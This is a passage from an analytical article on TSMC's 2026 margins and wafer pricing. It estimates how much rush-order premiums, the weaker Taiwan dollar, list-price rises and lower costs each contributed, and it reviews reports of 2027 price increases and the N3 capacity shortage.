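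Depreciation alone could have had a larger effect. If it equalled a fifth of revenue in 2025 and then grew by 19% while revenue grew by 30%, which are JPMorgan's growth rates, it would fall to 18.3% of revenue and add 1.7 points to the margin over the year. In October, TSMC forecast revenue growth of about 44%, which would raise the gain to 3.5 points. The one-fifth share is only an assumption, but the calculation shows why a company with expensive factories becomes more profitable when sales rise quickly.

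### How much of the rise premiums could explain

The margin rose by 6.7 points between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Under the most generous assumptions, no customer paid a rush premium at the start of that period, and a tenth of all TSMC's revenue carried a 100% premium by the end. By the formula, the margin would then rise from 59.5% to 63.2%, a gain of 3.7 points, or slightly more than half of the actual increase. If only a tenth of N3 revenue carried the premium, the gain would be 0.6 to 1.1 points, or between a twelfth and a sixth of the increase.

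Premiums would have had to increase TSMC's revenue by about 20% to explain the whole rise in its margins. Customers would have had to pay double for a fifth of all its wafers by value, or about 70% of its N3 wafers, and with so many rush orders, priority would have meant very little.

TSMC's sales figures also count against the generous reading. Doubling the price of a tenth of all sales would increase revenue by 10%, but TSMC's revenue in US dollars grew by only about 8.5% over the two quarters, from $33.1 billion to $35.9 billion. The rest of TSMC's sales would have had to shrink slightly during a severe shortage, just as higher normal prices were taking effect. That is unlikely, though possible, since revenue from smartphone chips fell by 11% in the first quarter.

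The starting assumption is also doubtful, because JPMorgan's survey had reached the press by 11 November 2025, and some customers may already have been paying rush premiums in the third quarter. If so, the premiums could have raised the margin after that only if revenue from them increased. If a tenth of N3 wafers carried the same premium in both periods, the premiums' contribution to the change in margin was close to zero, because N3 rose only from 23% to 25% of wafer revenue.

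Quarterly changes in margin don't follow N3 revenue closely either. The largest increase, 3.9 points, came in the first quarter of 2026, when N3's share of wafer revenue fell from 28% to 25%. N3 revenue in dollars fell by about 5%, assuming wafers made up the same share of total sales as before. Rush premiums on N3 could still have grown that quarter, even though total N3 revenue fell.

Part of the increase in TSMC's margin came from lower costs, which premiums don't explain. TSMC's reported margins and exchange rates imply that its production costs fell from about NT$401 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to NT$383 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If costs had stayed at NT$401 billion, the first-quarter margin would have been about 64.6%, so lower costs account for roughly 1.5 points of the increase. Some of that may be a matter of timing, because TSMC held more unfinished and unsold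 wafers at the end of March, and a company counts the cost of making a wafer against its margin only when it sells the wafer.

TSMC's January forecast would not have included premiums on rush orders placed in February, so those premiums would have pushed first-quarter results above the forecast. The margin beat the middle of TSMC's forecast range by 2.2 points, and revenue beat the middle of its range by $0.7 billion. The exchange rate was almost exactly what TSMC had assumed. Even if the entire $0.7 billion had been rush premiums with no added costs, it would have raised the margin only from 64% to 64.7%. The other 1.5 points must have come from lower costs than the forecast implied.

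TSMC attributed most of the surprise to higher utilisation and lower costs, which is consistent with this calculation. TSMC could have included some rush income from orders already on its books in its January forecast. But late rush orders cannot have been the main reason the first-quarter margin was so much better than expected.

### The exchange rate and extra output

Exchange rates affect TSMC's margin in almost the same way as a premium. TSMC charges most customers in US dollars but pays many of its costs in Taiwan dollars. When the Taiwan dollar weakens by 1%, each sale in US dollars is worth 1% more in local currency, while those costs stay the same. According to VectorShift's summary of the October 2025 call, TSMC's rule of thumb is that a 1% currency move changes gross margin by about 0.4 points. The premium formula gives the same result for 1% of extra revenue at a 60% margin.

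The average exchange rate was NT$29.91 to the US dollar in the third quarter of 2025 and NT$31.01 in the fourth. The difference between TSMC's growth in Taiwan dollars and in US dollars implies a rate of about NT$31.6 in the first quarter of 2026. Each US dollar of sales was therefore worth 5.6% more in Taiwan dollars than two quarters earlier. Even with no change in what customers paid, that would add about 2.2 points to the margin, which is a third of the total increase and at least twice what rush premiums on N3 would add.

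Extra output from existing factories raises margins in a similar way. On the January call, C.C. Wei said TSMC had used AI to improve productivity in its factories and described a gain of 1% or 2% as "free to TSMC". If the company sold 1% to 2% more wafers without spending more, its margin would rise from 60% to between 60.4% and 60.8%. But each additional wafer needs silicon, chemicals and electricity, so the increase would be somewhat smaller.

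If TSMC makes 10% more N3 wafers at the normal price, it adds as much revenue as it would by doubling the price of 10% of its existing output. TSMC ran its N3 lines above their rated output, and the extra wafers could easily have added more to its margin than rush premiums did. They also gave customers more chips.

### The January price rises and the average price

Normal prices for the most advanced processes also rose in January 2026, by 6% to 10% according to JPMorgan. N3 and N5 together supplied 63% of wafer revenue in the fourth quarter of 2025. A rise of 6% to 10% on both would increase revenue by 3.8% to 6.3% and lift a 60% margin to between 61.5% and 62.4%. Even a 3% rise would add 0.7 points, about as much as rush premiums on a tenth of N3, so a small increase for most customers can be worth more to TSMC than a 100% premium for a few.

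But not all of this would have reached TSMC's margin in the first quarter. If customers pay the price in force when they order, many of the wafers TSMC shipped in January and February were sold at the old price, because they had entered the factory the previous autumn. On the January call, Brett Simpson of Arete Research asked whether the first-quarter forecast included price increases. TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, did not answer that part of the question.

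According to TSMC, Huang said that over the last few years the benefit of higher prices had been "just enough to cover the inflation cost" of equipment, materials and labour. Taken literally, this means higher prices kept the margin from falling but did not raise it. The statement presumably covers everything customers paid, including any rush premiums. However, it describes the years up to 2025, so higher prices may have contributed more in 2026.

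The following estimates compare these causes. They all start from the margin of 59.5% in the third quarter of 2025 and assume no increase in costs.

| Possible cause | Extra revenue | Effect on gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker Taiwan dollar | 5.6% | 2.2 points |
| Price rise of 6% to 10% on N3 and N5 | 3.8% to 6.3% | 1.5 to 2.4 points |
| Rush premiums on 10% of N3 | 1.4% to 2.8% | 0.6 to 1.1 points |
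| Rush premiums on 10% of all wafers | 5% to 10% | 1.9 to 3.7 points |
| Actual increase to Q1 2026 | | 6.7 points |

With rush premiums on N3 alone, the first three causes account for 4.3 to 5.7 points. This leaves 1 to 2.4 points for higher utilisation and lower costs, roughly in line with the 1.5 points that came from the fall in production costs. If the premiums applied to a tenth of all wafers, the three causes would account for 5.6 to 8.3 points. The upper end is more than the whole increase and would leave nothing for the improvements that TSMC listed first.

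The lower estimates in the table also fit TSMC's sales better. A 6% price rise and a 50% premium on a tenth of N3 would account for about 5 of the 8.5 percentage points of revenue growth in US dollars. The upper estimates for the same two causes come to about 9 points, which would mean TSMC sold fewer or cheaper wafers than before.

JPMorgan forecast a 20% increase in the blended average selling price, but that average can rise without any change in individual prices if customers buy more N3 wafers and fewer cheap ones. N3 wafers also cost more to make, so the forecast does not show that price played a much larger role in the margin. If TSMC had charged 20% more for exactly the same wafers, its margin under the formula would have risen from 59.5% to about 66%, which matches the first-quarter result almost exactly, but only by coincidence.

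Rush premiums on a tenth of N3 would raise the average price by 1.4% to 2.8%, and the January price rises would add a further 3.8% to 6.3%. For the total increase to reach 20%, the shift towards more expensive types of wafer would have to add another 10% to 14%. This fits JPMorgan's explanation in April. According to GMT8 Press, the bank expected N3 revenue to double in 2026, with high-performance computing making up about two-thirds of N3 demand. It also forecast an 8% increase in the number of wafers shipped, so by its figures TSMC's growth depended mainly on selling higher-value wafers.

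A higher average price can add little to the gross margin, as happened in 2025. Simpson estimates that TSMC's average wafer price also rose by around 20% that year, but its gross margin increased by only 3.8 points, to 59.9%. Higher utilisation and lower costs helped raise the margin, while the exchange rate reduced it.

N3 initially lowered TSMC's overall margin. TSMC's newest processes usually have lower margins than its older ones because customers' payments must cover the depreciation of new equipment. In April, Huang said he expected N3's gross margin to catch up with the company average in the second half of 2026, so it was still below average in the first half, even with any rush premiums included. The premiums would have helped it catch up. If a tenth of N3 wafers carried a premium of 50% to 100%, a 60% margin on N3 would rise to between 61.9% and 63.6%.

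### What TSMC said about rush orders

No one mentioned hot runs, rush orders or premiums for speed on TSMC's earnings calls in January, April or July 2026, or in the prepared remarks in October 2025 and October 2026. TSMC names only the main reasons for a change in margin, so it could easily have left out a contribution of half a point. Three or four points would have been much harder to omit, because TSMC did mention the exchange rate, which had a smaller effect. The omission fits the N3 reading better than the company-wide one.

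JPMorgan's Gokul Hariharan had chances to raise the subject when he asked questions on the January, April and July calls. In July he asked how TSMC thought about its profitability now that memory makers were earning more. Wei replied that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin but did not want to squeeze customers out of the market. He said, according to TSMC, that the company does not suddenly raise its prices four- or fivefold. In April he had told another analyst that TSMC does not change its pricing "dramatically".

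Neither answer rules out rush premiums, because Wei was describing the prices all customers pay. A customer who chooses faster service can still get ordinary service at the ordinary price. But his answers suggest that TSMC did not see the shortage mainly as an opportunity to charge more.

On the July call, Huang warned that N2 would reduce the margin by 3 to 4 points in the third quarter, but said that further cost improvement and "very strong demand for our leading-edge technologies" would partly offset this. Strong demand can raise a margin by filling factories or by allowing a company to charge more, and Huang did not say which he meant. He could have meant rush premiums, or equally N3 lines running above their rated output.

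### When N2 began to lower the margin

The margin fell by 1.3 points in the third quarter of 2026, to 66.4%. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributed the fall to larger shipments of N2 wafers, as TSMC did. N2's share of wafer revenue rose from 3% to 8% in one quarter.

If N2 reduced the margin by the 3 to 4 points that Huang had forecast, other changes must have added between 1.7 and 2.7 points. A slightly weaker Taiwan dollar accounts for about 0.4 points of that. N3's share of wafer revenue rose from 30% to 33%, which gave rush premiums a larger base. But if a tenth of N3 wafers were still rush orders, that rise would have added only about a tenth of a point, even at a 100% premium. For rush orders to contribute a full point, the share of N3 wafers sold at double the normal price would have had to rise from 10% to about 19% in three months.

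## From rush fees to higher prices for everyone, March to December 2026

TSMC made many more N3 wafers in 2026 than JPMorgan had expected when it first reported the rush premiums, but customers still wanted more. From June, press reports about TSMC's prices focused less on rush fees and more on increases for all customers.

### More N3 wafers, and still too few

In March, Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to fall short of demand for another two years because it lacked cleanroom space, the dust-free area where chipmaking machines run. TSMC cannot install more machines until it builds more. Until then, one customer could get more N3 wafers only if another gave some up. AI chip designers had "clear priority" over designers of phone and PC chips, who could keep older products on sale for longer or skip ahead to N2. This seems to conflict with Wei's statement in April that TSMC does not play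 favourites, unless he meant only that it treats competitors in the same market alike.

JPMorgan described a similar squeeze in the note reported on 3 April. According to GMT8 Press, the bank found that demand for AI computing had jumped within two to three months as people took up AI agents such as Claude Code. Most designers of high-performance chips had already reserved N3 and N2 capacity for 2027. JPMorgan expected N3 utilisation to exceed 120% in 2026 and 110% in 2027, whereas Chiam and colleagues expected it to pass 100% only in the second half of 2026. The two teams probably used different figures for rated capacity.

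TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, cited supply-chain sources in reporting that TSMC had raised its N3 capacity to between 160,000 and 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter. In November 2025, JPMorgan had expected no more than 145,000 by the end of 2026, and Nvidia had reportedly asked TSMC to reach 160,000. TSMC had therefore met Nvidia's request by the middle of 2026 but still could not clear its backlog. If a tenth of N3 wafers were still rush orders, the number of rush wafers had risen from between 10,000 and 13,000 a month to between 16,000 and 17,500.

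An article from May had put N3 capacity much lower, at about 130,000 wafers a month. The two figures may measure different things, since lines rated at 130,000 wafers would produce 156,000 at the 120% utilisation JPMorgan gave.

TSMC's sales fit the higher figure. Revenue in the third quarter was $46.7 billion. If wafers made up 85% of that, N3's 33% share of wafer revenue was worth about $13.1 billion. At JPMorgan's price of $26,000 to $30,000 a wafer, TSMC sold 146,000 to 168,000 N3 wafers a month. Because wafers take a long time to make, most of these would have entered the factory in the second quarter. The price is rough, and any rush premiums or price rises would lower the estimate.

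Demand still exceeded supply despite the extra wafers. On TSMC's July call, Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank said analysts assumed demand for N3 and newer processes was 30% to 50% above what TSMC could supply, and asked whether the true figure was much larger. Wei would not give a number but called the gap "very big". In October, as chip shares fell across Asia, TSMC said it had seen no sign of weaker demand and expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. In December, EconoTimes reported that Broadcom still needed more wafers from TSMC.

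### New factories and a larger budget

By October, TSMC was adding four N3 factories, two of them in Tainan. 张's transcript of the October call gives these dates:

| New N3 factory | Start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, announced in April 2026 | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second factory | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, announced in October 2026 | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second factory | 2028 |

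None of these factories could supply chips in 2026. Even the first is unlikely to ship many finished wafers before the second half of 2027, because wafers take so long to make. TSMC described the Arizona date as slightly earlier than planned, but JPMorgan had expected wafers from there in early 2027.

N2 may bring some relief sooner, because TSMC expects to more than double the N2 family's annual capacity in 2027, which will let phone chip designers move off N3. However, Chiam and colleagues expected AI chips to take up the freed capacity and use 86% of N3 output in 2027, up from just under 60% in 2026.

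In July, TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, and in October it kept to the new range. Wei attributed the increase mainly to demand, but also to the higher prices TSMC now paid for its machines. Because of those prices, the budget bought less extra capacity than an increase of about 15% suggests. TSMC also announced another $100 billion for Arizona, but the money is for packaging and for processes of 2 nanometres and below, so it will add no N3 wafers.

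Packaging remained a problem too. In March, Chiam and colleagues thought the CoWoS shortage was easing, but in July, Wei said packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. He welcomed Intel's competing packaging technology, because a customer who packages chips elsewhere still buys wafers from TSMC.

### Price rises in the second half of 2026

Accounts of TSMC's pricing plans conflicted from the start. *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, 'It will be a long time'* (Morales, 2026) reported that Wei told the shareholders' meeting on 4 June that he would keep prices stable. Culpium reported that Wei told the same meeting he "would like to" raise prices, and that Wendell Huang told the BBC that day that he did not rule out an increase. Both accounts of Wei's remarks could be accurate. He may have said that he wanted higher prices but would not impose them suddenly, which is close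 to what he told investors in July.

Several sources told Culpium that TSMC's senior managers had been telling sales staff since early 2026 to find ways to charge more. The managers had watched memory makers raise prices and wanted TSMC to benefit too. If that is right, JPMorgan was too quick in March to dismiss rumours of a new increase as a repeat of the one that took effect in January.

Reports differed on the size and scope of the increase. TechNode's sources expected TSMC to charge up to 15% more for N3 in the second half of 2026. Culpium reported that TSMC had told customers it would raise prices for every process from 7 nanometres down, which together brought in three quarters of its wafer revenue. These increases seemed to range from 5% to 10%, but Culpium's sources gave conflicting figures, possibly because the increase varied by customer. Some customers were already paying more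 in June, and TSMC had told others to allow for higher prices in their orders.

TSMC told Culpium that its pricing was "strategic, not opportunistic". Culpium took this as a tacit admission of a price increase, but it is a stock answer that neither confirms nor denies one. Huang had used the same words on the January earnings call.

Culpium estimated that an average price rise of 5% on about $70 billion of second-half sales would add at least 2 percentage points to TSMC's gross margin for the year. That looks too high, because the rise would bring in $3.5 billion, or about 2% of Culpium's estimate of TSMC's annual revenue, which would add only 0.7 points at a margin of about 66%. The $3.5 billion is still more than rush premiums were likely to raise. At the output TechNode reported, premiums of 50% to 100% on a tenth of N3 wafers would bring in $1.2 billion to $3.2 billion over six months.

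### A surcharge on extra wafers

In July, Taiwanese media reported that TSMC had notified several chip designers of price increases on its older processes from January 2027, according to TechNode's *TSMC to raise mature-node foundry prices starting January 2027* (2026). A week later, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported 2027 increases of up to 10% on both advanced and older processes, according to TechNews 科技新報's *傳台積電 2027 年調漲晶圓代工價格！先進、成熟製程最高漲 10%* (2026). TSMC wanted to recover the higher costs of materials, equipment and overseas factories, and had reportedly finished negotiating with customers. Sohail's *TSMC Plans To Raise Semiconductor Prices By 10% In 2027* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson as again saying the decision was "not opportunistic".

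Shilov (2026) reported in *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* that TSMC would raise base prices for advanced processes by 5% to 10%. Customers who wanted more high-performance computing capacity than they first requested would pay a further 10% to 15% on the additional amount.

Suppose an N3 wafer costs $28,000 in 2026, and a designer that has arranged to buy 10,000 in 2027 asks for 2,000 more. A 10% base increase raises the price of all 12,000 wafers to $30,800 each. If the surcharge is 15% of the old price, the additional 2,000 cost $35,000 each. The total bill is 12.5% higher than at 2026 prices, because the 25% increase in the headline applies only to the additional wafers.

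This surcharge is for extra volume and is much smaller than a rush premium, which is for faster delivery. TSMC's 2005 contract with Spansion also included a charge for extra volume.

If TSMC defines the original volume as the customer's own forecast, a designer can avoid the surcharge by forecasting too much and cutting the order later. That would make it harder for TSMC to work out how many wafers its customers need, unless the designer also had to commit money to the forecast.

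### Larger increases and cash terms

Later reports gave higher figures. Tom's Hardware reported that TSMC was considering a 20% increase for CoWoS packaging. In October, 金融界's *再涨价！消息称台积电先进晶圆价格2027Q1拟计划再上调6%~8%* (2026) carried a Korean report that TSMC would raise the price of its most advanced wafers by 6% to 8% in the first quarter of 2027, on top of a 10% to 20% increase it had already decided on. Together, the two increases would raise prices by 17% to 30%. The October report is weak evidence because 金融界 was reposting another site's summary of an article that relied on unnamed industry sources.

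On the October call, Wei said that TSMC's pricing was flexible and depended on the technology and production location, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價*. He gave no percentages. The next day, DIGITIMES journalist Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* that supply-chain sources thought TSMC was becoming more open about its bargaining power.

In November, Taiwanese chip designers began to receive notices that prices would rise by 10% to more than 20% for 2027, according to TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026). TSMC was only one of the foundries involved. TrendForce expected foundry prices to rise by 5% to 20%, with the sharpest increases on 8-inch (200 mm) wafers, an older and smaller format than TSMC uses for N3. The upper figures may therefore not apply to N3.

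| Account | Reported increase | What it covers | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechNode | Up to 15% | N3 | Second half of 2026 |
| Culpium, June | About 5% to 10% | TSMC, 7 nm and below | Under way by June 2026 |
| TechNews 科技新報, July | Up to 10% | TSMC, advanced and older processes | 2027 |
| Shilov, July | 5% to 10%, plus 10% to 15% on extra capacity | TSMC, advanced processes; surcharge on high-performance computing | 2027 |
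| 金融界, October | 6% to 8%, on top of 10% to 20% | TSMC's most advanced wafers | First quarter of 2027 |
| TechSpot, November | 10% to more than 20% | TSMC and other foundries | First quarter of 2027 |

The figures for 2027 are hard to reconcile. If TSMC had finished negotiating by July, it should not have needed to announce larger increases in the autumn. It may have reopened the talks as costs rose, or the later reports may have mixed different customers, products and foundries. JPMorgan's April forecast was lower than any of these figures, at 4% to 5% for advanced processes, and depended on a rise in Taiwan's electricity prices.

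TSMC has confirmed its spending plans, its new factories and a large gap between supply and demand. It has said it wants customers to pay for the value it provides, but has not confirmed the size of any price increase or the surcharge on extra capacity. The reports agree well enough that higher prices in 2027 are very likely, but not well enough to establish the amount for an N3 wafer.

TechSpot also relayed a claim from the Chinese site Kuai Keji that TSMC was setting a credit limit for each customer and requiring cash for any part of an order above it. TSMC reportedly based the limit on the customer's balance sheet, past defaults, industry position and prospects. When allocating capacity, it also considered how far the customer's data centres had progressed.

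Customers had previously prepaid TSMC mainly to reserve capacity. The reported credit limits would instead protect TSMC from customers that ordered more wafers than they could pay for. This would favour established companies with plenty of cash over newer AI chip designers, even if both paid the same price per wafer. The report of credit limits rests on one site's unnamed sources, but it is consistent with TSMC's statement in October that it considers cloud companies' finances when it plans capacity.

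### Why TSMC might charge less than it could

When a customer pays double to jump the queue, TSMC's normal prices seem too low to balance supply and demand. By this argument, if TSMC raised them until customers wanted only as many wafers as it could make, nobody would need to pay so much to go first.

There is good evidence for this conclusion besides the rush premiums. Memory was also in short supply, and its makers raised prices by 65% to 90% in the first quarter of 2026 alone, according to Culpium. TSMC's reported increases were a fraction of that, although Wei described the shortage of advanced wafers as very large. TSMC also allocates N3 wafers by negotiation, which it would have less need to do if price alone limited demand.

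TSMC has reasons not to auction its capacity, even if an auction would bring in more money at first. When Wei ruled out sudden large price increases in July, he presented TSMC as a partner customers can trust and said the company needed only enough margin to keep expanding.

TSMC has a commercial reason to keep designers' trust, because they commit to it years in advance. A designer with a finished N3 product cannot leave when the price doubles, but can choose another foundry for a later generation. Chiam and colleagues noted that Samsung had already won work from Tesla and Nvidia, and that the US government supported Intel. According to the Korean report that 金融界 carried, some of TSMC's customers had begun to look for other suppliers, and Qualcomm and AMD were among the companies under pressure from higher costs.

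An auction would also have done little to increase supply in 2026. TSMC was short of cleanroom space, which takes years to build, and it was already spending heavily to add more. Higher bids would mostly have moved wafers from phone chip designers to AI chip designers. That would have made TSMC more dependent on AI and weakened customers it might need if AI spending fell. Wei said in July that he expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030, but was not sure whether there would be a dip before then.

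### What a rush premium shows about scarcity

TSMC's normal wafer prices were probably below what customers would have paid in 2026, but a rush premium of 100% is a poor measure of the gap, partly because customers pay it to get wafers sooner. A designer might pay double for a wafer that would otherwise miss its packaging slot, but not for an additional wafer with no deadline.

Rush premiums can also exist without a severe shortage, as Tower Semiconductor's price list suggests. High premiums on a large share of N3 output point to long queues, which show that the factory is nearly full but not how many customers TSMC has turned away.

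The surcharge on extra capacity is more relevant because it applies to volume. If AI chip designers accepted it, they were willing to pay at least 15% to 25% more than the 2026 price for additional wafers. Some might have paid far more, since TSMC set the charge itself. Their acceptance would also be much better evidence of a shortage than a rush premium of the same size. So far, there is only a report that TSMC planned the surcharge, and no evidence that any customer paid it.

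A second problem is that what a few urgent buyers would pay says little about what other customers would pay. Suppose TSMC can make 100 lots and customers want 140 at the normal price, which is within the range Sanders mentioned. Ten of the 140 are so urgent that their buyers would pay double. To balance supply and demand, TSMC has to raise the price until customers give up 40 lots. If a 20% increase would achieve that, then 20% is enough, however much the buyers of the ten most urgent lots would pay.

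Some buyers are sensitive to price. TechSpot reported that Taiwanese designers of low-end chips could not absorb the whole increase for 2027 and might abandon some products if their customers refused to share it. These companies mostly use older processes, so their reaction is only weak evidence of how N3 buyers would react. In the earlier example of chip costs, a 20% rise in the price of an N3 wafer would add about $10 to the cost of a phone processor and $255 to that of an AI accelerator. Phone chip designers, who were already facing weak sales, would probably cut their orders first.

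This objection weakens as phone chips leave N3. If AI chips take 86% of N3 output in 2027, as Chiam and colleagues forecast, few phone chip orders will be left to cut, and AI chip designers would have to give up wafers themselves. They sell much more expensive products, so it might take a much larger price increase to make them do so. The price needed to balance supply and demand for N3 could therefore rise in 2027 even if the wafer shortage stayed the same.

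The third difficulty is that customers order too much when they expect a shortage. A designer who expects to receive only 80% of an order has reason to ask for 125% of what it needs. Two designers may also book wafers for the same data centre, each hoping to win the contract. When Gokul Hariharan asked in July how TSMC plans capacity, Wei said he believed that every customer told him the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". In November 2025, Chen's sources already suspected Nvidia of asking for more than it needed.

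Inflated orders weaken any estimate of scarcity based on what customers say they want, including Wei's November 2025 remark that capacity was about three times short. Rush premiums are more reliable evidence because customers have to pay them, and a customer gains little by paying double for a wafer it can't use. A frightened customer might still rush wafers that could have waited.

TSMC tried to allow for this. In July, Wei said it was checking the buildings, locations and server racks of AI data centres to make sure its chips would not end up in storage. By October, it had sent its own teams to examine construction and power supply in the US, and said the results were good. Such checks can reveal when two designers are counting on the same building. 박 reported that TSMC still estimated that demand exceeded supply after allowing for construction, power and customers' finances.

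TSMC has not published that estimate, and it had an interest in reassuring investors while chip shares were falling. Its spending is more persuasive than its statements because it committed to N3 factories that will open as late as 2028, when many customers will have moved to N2. If the orders prove to be inflated, TSMC will bear the cost of the empty lines. Cash terms would shift some of that risk to customers. If TSMC enforces them in 2027, padding an order will become expensive, and its orders will be a better guide to real demand than those of 2026.
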